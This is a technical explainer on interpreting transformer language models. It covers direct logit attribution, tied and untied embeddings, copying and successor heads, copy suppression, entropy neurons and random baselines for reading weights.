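If a component's negative score hardly changes when the current token stays the same but the text before it changes, the component is probably responding to the token itself. Adding the embedding's score to the scores of the components that rewrite it also helps. In GPT-2, the first MLP does much of this rewriting, so the sum of its score and the embedding's is easier to interpret than either one alone.

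Later components don't have to cancel the embedding. In the example, "York" ends up above "New" as long as they raise its logit by more than 10 relative to that of "New", and they could do this without lowering "New". But many next tokens are usually plausible, and lowering the current token's logit may be simpler than raising all of theirs.

Raw scores can also exaggerate the current token's advantage. In GPT-Neo 125M, most of the embedding's raw score for its own token comes from a large offset that all the token vectors share, which raises every logit by about the same amount. Without centring over the vocabulary, that score would be about 14 times too large.

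### Components that erase earlier outputs

Components also cancel each other in untied models. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found an example in GELU-4L, an untied model with four layers and a width of 512. One attention head in the first layer writes a vector that stays in the residual stream until the third layer. There, six of the eight heads write in the opposite direction and together remove a median of 91% of it.

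Subtracting the first head's output from what the six heads read tests whether they were responding to it. With this change, 91% of that output was still in the residual stream after the third layer's attention heads had run, compared with 12% normally.

Direct logit attribution gives the first head and the erasing heads large scores of opposite sign. Janiak and colleagues measured both contributions to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions in a sample of 30 texts. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasing heads offset about 61% of the first head's contribution on average.

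They then looked for prompts where the score would be misleading. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the first head appears to favour "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its score stayed about the same, so the head can't have been using the sentence about the cupboard. Three other prompts gave the same result. For comparison, they replaced the inputs of four other heads with high scores, and those scores changed substantially.

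These are deliberate worst cases, because the tokens were chosen for having output vectors aligned with the first head's output. Tying doesn't cause the erasure, since GELU-4L is untied. The vocabulary isn't the cause either, because the erasure is visible in the residual stream without using W_U.

Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, so a head's constant preference for certain tokens cancels out. They also recommend activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt and measures the effect on the final prediction. Both checks would also help with the current token's score in tied models.

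### Answers with several tokens

A direct score needs a column of W_U, so it exists only for single tokens. The TransformerLens token lookup function raises an error if the text has more than one token. When a word is split, as GPT-2 splits "Italia" into "It" and "alia", scoring either token alone has the same drawbacks as with the logit lens.

When a word is split into tokens, such as "It" and "alia", scores based on log-probability are easier to combine than raw scores, because each position's raw scores have their own divisor and arbitrary shift. A word's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the probability-weighted scores can be added across positions. This sum still mixes predicting the word with completing it, so it is best to report the first token's score separately too.

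The opposite case is an answer that corresponds to several alternative tokens, such as "Paris" with and without a leading space. Their combined logit is

ln(exp(z_1) + exp(z_2))

which isn't a sum of contributions from components. For small changes, it behaves like a weighted average of the two logits, with weights given by a softmax over them. If the logits are 10 and 8, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which tests whether open models can explain closed ones, notes that its projection is exact for single-token labels apart from rounding. Combining several tokens makes it an approximation and also changes the scale of the scores.

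This approximation is therefore necessary more often for models with more spellings of a word in their vocabulary. The alternative is to choose one spelling for every model, but this ignores components that promote the other spellings.

### Comparing scores between models

Without a softcap, a contribution of 2 to a logit difference multiplies the odds between the two tokens by about 7 in any model. But its importance within the model depends on the total difference, since 2 is half of 4 but a tenth of 20. A confident model can therefore have larger scores throughout without relying more on any particular head.

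Dividing by the total logit difference gives each component's share:

share(c) = o_c · (u_t − u_j) / (h_L · (u_t − u_j))

The frozen divisor s cancels, as does any vector m added to all columns. For LayerNorm models, the denominator uses the mean-subtracted h_L and omits the constant from the bias β. Vocabulary size has no direct effect because only two tokens enter the formula, but scores for a single token's log-probability depend on every other token in the vocabulary.

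Shares become very large when contributions nearly cancel. If one component contributes 10 and another −9, the total is 1 and the shares are 1,000% and −900%. This is a particular risk in tied models when one of the two tokens is the current token, because the embedding and the components that offset it can both have large scores. Reporting the total alongside the shares makes these cases easy to spot.

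Shares also become smaller when a model has more components. *Gemma* reports 18 layers with 8 attention heads each for Gemma 2B, and 28 layers with 16 heads each for Gemma 7B. If each MLP counts as one component, Gemma 2B has 162 components and Gemma 7B has 476, so the average share is about 0.6% in Gemma 2B and 0.2% in Gemma 7B, although both have tied embeddings and the same vocabulary. Comparing whole layers, or the combined share of the top few heads, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

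### What direct scores miss

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* tests direct scores with LOCOS, a method for finding attention heads that retrieve an answer from a long text when the question is worded differently from the text. For example, a head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write a vector that raises the logit of "Yuki", the name of the person the question is about.

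For each head, LOCOS calculates how much the information from each position in the text contributes to the answer's logit. It then takes the contribution from the relevant passage and subtracts the contribution from the rest of the text, adjusted for length, so anything a head adds equally at every position cancels out.

This doesn't remove the arbitrary part of the score. If we add m to every column of W_U, the LOCOS score still changes whenever the head's output along m differs between the passage and the rest of the text. The paper justifies using the answer's column alone by calling it the dominant term in the gradient of the loss. However, the answer's column has weight 1 − p in that gradient, where p is the answer's probability, and the other columns' weights also add up to 1 − p. The full gradient therefore depends on the difference between the answer's column and a weighted average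 of the others, much like a logit difference.

LOCOS still finds important heads. In Qwen3 8B, disabling the 50 heads with the highest LOCOS scores reduced the model's retrieval test score from 0.401 to 0, while disabling the 50 chosen by the best existing method reduced it to 0.292. Disabling heads with strongly negative LOCOS scores had little effect.

The paper lists three things that a direct score misses: the final normalisation, later attention heads that can strengthen or cancel what a head writes, and later MLPs that can turn it into something that points towards the answer. The LOCOS formula leaves out the normalisation, and the paper argues that this doesn't affect how heads rank at a given position. That is true of the divisor, but a gain that varies between entries could change the ranking. A direct score also misses components that work mainly through the divisor, such as the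 entropy neurons described in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

A tuned lens can correct part of this. Instead of multiplying a head's output by the answer's column directly, the corrected score first applies the translator matrix A_l for the head's layer:

(o_c A_l) · u_t

The translator's constant vector cancels when LOCOS subtracts the rest of the text. But A_l is the same for every prompt, so it can only reflect the average effect of later attention heads, whose behaviour depends on the text. The tuned lens is also linear and relies on correlations, and both limits apply here.

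The paper tried this correction on Gemma 3 27B, which has tied embeddings. With or without it, the high-scoring heads were mostly in layers 35 to 60, but two heads in layer 11 scored highly only with the correction. The range of scores differed by a factor of about 100, from ±0.75 on one scale to ±75 on the other, so even two readouts of the same model can have very different units.

The correction had mixed results when the researchers disabled the heads it selected. Gemma 3 27B was the only model where a simpler score, based only on where heads attend, did clearly better than LOCOS for larger groups of heads. Disabling the 20 heads chosen by the simpler score reduced performance to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for those chosen by LOCOS. The tuned lens closed much of this gap for the largest groups, but the direct score picked more important heads when the group was small. In what it calls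 an exploratory test on 100 prompts, *Surrogate Fidelity* also replaced direct projections with tuned lenses and found no significant effect on its conclusions.

Activation patching captures the indirect effects that both scores miss. Only two of the ten heads with the highest LOCOS scores in Qwen3 8B, and three of the ten in Gemma 3 12B, were also in the top ten for patching. This overlap is far more than chance, because each model has hundreds of heads, but a high direct score is still weak evidence about any single head. The two methods may disagree partly because the patching test uses the logit difference between the answer's first token and its strongest rival, while LOCOS averages single-token scores over all the answer's tokens. A name that the tokenizer splits into four tokens therefore counts four times in the LOCOS average.

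In Gemma 3 12B, LOCOS also gave high scores to several first-layer heads that patching didn't identify. The paper suggests that later layers may change or cancel what these heads write, or that other heads can take over when a single one is patched. Tying could also explain the high scores. First-layer heads read the token embeddings before any MLP has changed them, and in a tied model these embeddings are also the output vectors. A head that copies the embedding of a name largely unchanged would get a high direct score for that name, whether or not later layers use it. The untied Qwen3 8B had no such heads in its top ten, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the effect of tying would need a separate test.

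Patching every head takes roughly 100 times as much computation as a LOCOS run, so direct scores are still useful for choosing which heads to patch, especially in large models.

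## Which scores computed from weights assume tied embeddings?

Many claims about how a language model works come from multiplying its weight matrices, without running the model on any text. A typical calculation starts at the embedding matrix W_E, passes through one attention head, and ends at the unembedding matrix W_U. The calculation is valid for both tied and untied models if it uses the right matrix at each end, but the same score can mean different things. A head that passes on part of an embedding unchanged gets the highest possible copying score in a tied model, but can score close to zero in an untied one.

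### The copying score

An attention head decides how much to attend to each position, then writes something based on what it finds there. If it attends only to a position with vector x, it writes x W_OV, where W_OV is a d-by-d matrix made from the head's weights. For a head that reads raw embeddings, and leaving out the normalisation, the effect on the logits is

C = W_E W_OV W_U

This table has a row for each token the head could attend to and a column for each token whose logit it could change. With 50,000 tokens, it has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarize it using the eigenvalues of C. An eigenvector is a mixture of tokens v for which vC = λv. Attending to that mixture adds λ times the same mixture to the logits, so a positive eigenvalue λ means these tokens promote themselves as a group. The sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values gives a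 score between −1 and 1.

A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In a one-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues and appeared to be copying. They warn that positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

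The non-zero eigenvalues of C are the same as those of the much smaller d by d matrix W_OV W_U W_E. In a tied model, W_U W_E is W_Eᵀ W_E, which never has negative eigenvalues. If a head copies some directions of the embedding unchanged and drops the rest, the non-zero eigenvalues of C are all positive, so the head gets a score of 1.

In an untied model, W_U W_E can have eigenvalues of any sign. If a head passes everything on unchanged, the eigenvalues of C add up to the sum of the dot products between each token's input vector and its output vector. These dot products are small if the two vectors are nearly perpendicular, as they are in the untied OLMo 1B. To copy a token, a head in such a model has to map the token's input vector to its output vector.

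An example with two tokens in two dimensions shows the difference. The input vectors are (1, 0) for the first token and (0, 1) for the second. The tied model uses the same vectors for output, while the untied model swaps them, so the first token's output vector is (0, 1) and the second's is (1, 0).

| Head | Eigenvalues, tied | Eigenvalues, untied |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the vector on unchanged | 1 and 1 | 1 and −1 |
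| Swaps the two entries | 1 and −1 | 1 and 1 |

The score is correct in all four cases. Judging copying from W_OV alone would be a mistake, as would using the same matrix for both the embedding and the unembedding in an untied model.

A tied model can also get a perfect score without copying anything useful. For the two tokens that imitated GPT-Neo's shared offset, A = (10, 1, 0) and B = (10.5, 0, 1), and a head that passes vectors on unchanged, the eigenvalues of C are 211.25 and 1, so the score is 1. But attending to A raises B's logit more than A's. Elhage and colleagues had this kind of exception in mind, and they suggest other measures. One is how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, which would catch this case.

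### Why work on GPT-2 replaces the raw embedding

By the middle layers of GPT-2, the raw embedding is a poor approximation of a head's input because the first MLP has already rewritten it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traces how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" with "John". Some of the 26 attention heads in its explanation copy the name to the output. The copy score for these heads measures how often the original name is among the top logits when the residual stream after the first MLP is multiplied by W_OV and W_U.

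*Copy Suppression* uses only the first MLP's output as the effective embedding. It leaves out the raw embedding because the later layers evidently don't need it. When the researchers subtracted the raw embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP, GPT-2 small's average loss on 3,000 documents fell from 3.047 to 3.044.

If E is the matrix of effective embeddings, the head's table becomes E W_OV W_U. The product W_U E doesn't have the form W_Eᵀ W_E, so a head no longer gets a high score just for passing a vector on unchanged. This amounts to treating GPT-2 as an untied model whose input matrix is E.

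The paper applies this to head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it counteracts the prediction "love", which makes "war" more likely. In the table E W_OV W_U, 84.7% of tokens are among the ten tokens whose logits they lower most. In real text, when the head attended substantially to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78% of cases.

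Tying is a bigger problem for the other half of the analysis, which examines what the head attends to. The attention score between two positions is q W_QK kᵀ, where q comes from the current position, k comes from the earlier one, and W_QK is another d-by-d matrix. The researchers represented a predicted token at the current position by setting q to the token's column of W_U, and they used effective embeddings for k. The predicted token had the highest attention score of all tokens in 95.7% of cases.

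In a tied model, however, the column of W_U for predicting "love" is also the raw embedding of "love" as the current token, so the head might simply match similar vectors. The researchers repeated the calculation with effective embeddings on both sides, and the match became much weaker. This is a good control if GPT-2 represents the current token in layer 10 mainly by its effective embedding, and the loss measurement supports that assumption. An untied model has different vectors for the two roles of "love", so it wouldn't need the control for this reason.

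Representing a prediction by its column of W_U also leaves out part of what the suppressing head responds to. In the task with names, the researchers split the name-copying heads' output into a part along the name's column and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part contributed slightly more to the suppressing head's attention than the part along the column. One possible reason is that, as Gu and colleagues' algebra implies, a token's column is generally not the direction that most selectively raises its logit.

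*Copy Suppression* considers whether these heads exist because of tying, since they could counteract a tied model's input echo. The strongest examples were in GPT-2 small and Stanford's versions of GPT-2, which are all tied. Copy suppression also appeared in the untied Pythia models, though it was weaker, so tying is not necessary for it. The difference in strength cannot be attributed to tying, because the Pythia models were also trained without dropout, a technique that randomly sets some values to zero during training.

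### Successor heads in tied and untied models

The effective embedding works in untied models too. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) used it to search GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models for heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "2" into "3". They calculated E W_OV W_U and tested the heads on eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and letters. A head passes for "Monday" if it raises the logit of "Tuesday" more than the logit of any other day. It counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of all the tokens.

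Successor heads have been found in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. GPT-2 XL has one, but GPT-2 large has none that meets the threshold, although both models are tied. The untied Pythia 1.4B and Llama 2 7B also have one. Whether a model has a successor head therefore doesn't depend on tying.

The test compares a token only with others in its sequence, so vocabulary size doesn't affect it directly. Random guessing would be right for about 3% of the tokens in the full set, far below the threshold of one half. But the tokenizer determines which tokens can be tested. Llama 2 splits numbers into single digits, so it has no tokens for 10 to 200, which make up most of the set. Without them, random guessing would be right for about 8% of the remaining tokens.

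The first MLP's output isn't directly comparable between model families either. In GPT-2, the first attention layer runs before the first MLP, so researchers have to remove the attention layer's output to get a vector that depends on only one token. In Pythia, the two run in parallel, so the first MLP doesn't receive that output.

Gould and colleagues also studied how the model's input and output representations relate. In both GPT-2 small and Pythia 1.4B, they decoded the first MLP's output with a tuned lens and got likely next words, such as "time" after "first" and "morning" after "Sunday". The correct successor came out less than 1% of the time. They then trained a linear map that sends each token's effective embedding to a vector that W_U decodes as the same token. The map was right for 97.4% of 1,000 held-out tokens.

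A single linear map can translate almost any token from the form that later layers read to the form that W_U scores. This suggests that comparing a head's W_OV with that map would be a stricter test of copying in untied models. The same test would suit GPT-2 once effective embeddings replace raw ones.

Running the model can show how much a head matters, which a score computed from weights alone can't. On 64 numbered lists, Pythia 1.4B's successor head contributed more to the correct next number than any other head. But on general text, predicting successors accounted for only 38% of the head's total reduction in loss. The head also helped with acronyms, which the successor score doesn't test.

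### Neurons that write where W_U barely reads

A score that uses only W_U doesn't depend on tying in the same way, but it can miss a component's main effect. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons in the last MLP that have large output weights but hardly change any logit directly. These entropy neurons make the residual-stream vector longer, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink.

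If two tokens have logits of 10 and 8, the odds between them are about 7 to 1. Doubling the divisor reduces the logits to 5 and 4 and the odds to about 2.7 to 1. The ranking stays the same, but the model is less confident. Direct logit attribution holds the divisor constant, so it assigns almost no effect to a neuron that acts by changing the divisor.

An entropy neuron needs to write along a direction that W_U maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 small's W_U maps 768 numbers to 50,257 logits, so no direction need have exactly zero effect. The claim is therefore about small singular values. Each singular value is the factor by which the matrix stretches vectors along one of 768 perpendicular directions. After centring W_U, Stolfo and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's singular values drop sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th of 768. The entropy neurons write almost entirely along the last dozen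 directions.

A random matrix wouldn't have directions with near-zero singular values, so GPT-2 must have learned them. The smallest singular value of a random matrix would be about 1 − √(d/|V|) times the typical one, which is 0.88 for GPT-2 small, 0.64 for Llama 2 7B and 0.91 for the first Gemma 2B. A larger vocabulary at the same width makes near-zero values even less likely by chance.

Stolfo and colleagues then measured how much of each neuron's effect on the loss disappears when the divisor is held constant. For the strongest entropy neurons, the shares were roughly these:

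| Model | Embeddings | Vocabulary | Share of the effect through the normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | tied | 50,257 | 80% |
| Llama 2 7B | untied | 32,000 | 80% |
| Gemma 2B | tied | 256,000 | 30 to 40% |
| Pythia 410M and 1B | untied | 50,304 | 30 to 40% |

Neither tying nor vocabulary size explains the pattern. Tied and untied models appear in both halves of the table, and GPT-2 and Pythia differ by a factor of two despite having vocabularies of almost the same size. Stolfo and colleagues suspect dropout instead. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The version with dropout had smaller singular values, especially among the last ten or so. This supports their idea, but they compared only one pair of models and did not measure the neurons.

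Tying does affect what else these directions can hold. If tokens' vectors in W_U barely differ along some direction, their input embeddings in a tied model barely differ there either, apart from the rescaling by the normalisation's gain. The direction therefore starts out with almost no information about the current token. In an untied model, the input embeddings could still differ along it. Elhage and colleagues found this kind of separation when they analysed the two matrices together, with some directions used by only one matrix.

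A single neuron can have a large effect. In one experiment, GPT-2 small processed the same 100 tokens of text twice in a row, which makes the second copy easy to predict. When the researchers capped one entropy neuron's activation at its average over the first copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. Normally, this neuron protects against confident errors about whether the repetition will continue.

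The sign of a neuron's direct effect can also be misleading. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in Pythia and GPT-2 small that raise or lower logits in proportion to the log of token frequency. One in Pythia 410M lowers common tokens and raises rare ones, so its weights make it appear to push predictions away from the overall token frequencies. On real text it pushes predictions toward those frequencies, because the model predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

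### Random baselines for readings of weights

Researchers also multiply weights by W_U to get a list of top tokens, and treat a list of related words as a sign of what the weights do. Belrose and colleagues tested this on a small Pythia model, which they call Pythia 125M. They scored each list by the average similarity of its tokens, using a separate set of word vectors. For comparison, they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and scored the results the same way.

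| Weights | Logit lens, real | Logit lens, shuffled | Tuned lens, real | Tuned lens, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W_OV, right singular vectors | 0.1164 | 0.0695 | 0.1667 | 0.1157 |
| W_OV, left singular vectors | 0.0745 | 0.0698 | 0.1240 | 0.1164 |
| MLP input weights | 0.0864 | 0.0689 | 0.1564 | 0.1262 |
| MLP output weights | 0.0796 | 0.0688 | 0.1630 | 0.1532 |

In the first row, real weights outscore shuffled weights by nearly the same amount with both lenses, 0.047 with the logit lens and 0.051 with the tuned lens. Someone who compared only the real scores would miss this and conclude that the tuned lens makes these weights 43% more interpretable. With the tuned lens, even shuffled weights score 0.1157, almost the same as the 0.1164 that real weights score with the logit lens. A translator probably turns even random vectors towards a limited set of directions, which would make their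 top tokens more alike.

Belrose and colleagues found a larger gap between real and shuffled weights with the tuned lens than with the logit lens for only five of the eight kinds of weights they tested, though they write that the gap is consistently larger. One exception is the MLP output weights, where the gap is 0.0108 with the logit lens and 0.0098 with the tuned lens.

The first two rows may also contain an error. The real W_OV and W_QK have identical scores to four decimal places, on both sides and with both lenses, although the scores for their shuffled versions differ. W_OV and W_QK are different matrices, so the researchers may have entered or calculated one set of scores twice.

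Most singular vectors were no more interpretable than random ones, and a small minority raised the average. Both lenses did poorly in preliminary tests on larger models. Belrose and colleagues also used these readings to find and switch off the neurons in OPT 125M that most promoted toxic words. The share of toxic outputs fell from 50% to 43% with the logit lens and to 39% with the tuned lens. The same approach had no significant effect on GPT-2 medium, GPT-Neo 125M or two Pythia models. OPT, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo all have tied embeddings, so tying doesn't predict where the approach works.

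A baseline from one model family can't be reused for another. Gemma's duplicate forms of the same word probably have similar output vectors, so even a random direction could produce a list of near-duplicates and a high similarity score. The baseline also depends on the model's width, d. To find entropy neurons, Stolfo and colleagues looked for low variance in the cosine between a neuron's output and the tokens' output vectors. For random directions this variance is about 1/d, or 0.0013 in GPT-2 small and 0.00024 in Llama 2 7B. Ordinary neurons in Llama 2 could therefore look unusual under a cut-off chosen for GPT-2.

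The baseline copying score also depends on how W_OV is randomized. If W_OV has random entries, positive and negative eigenvalues are equally likely whether or not the model is tied, and the score averages zero. If W_OV instead keeps a random set of directions and drops the others, the score in a tied model is always 1. Using both baselines would help separate heads that merely pass the embedding along from heads that have learned which tokens to promote.
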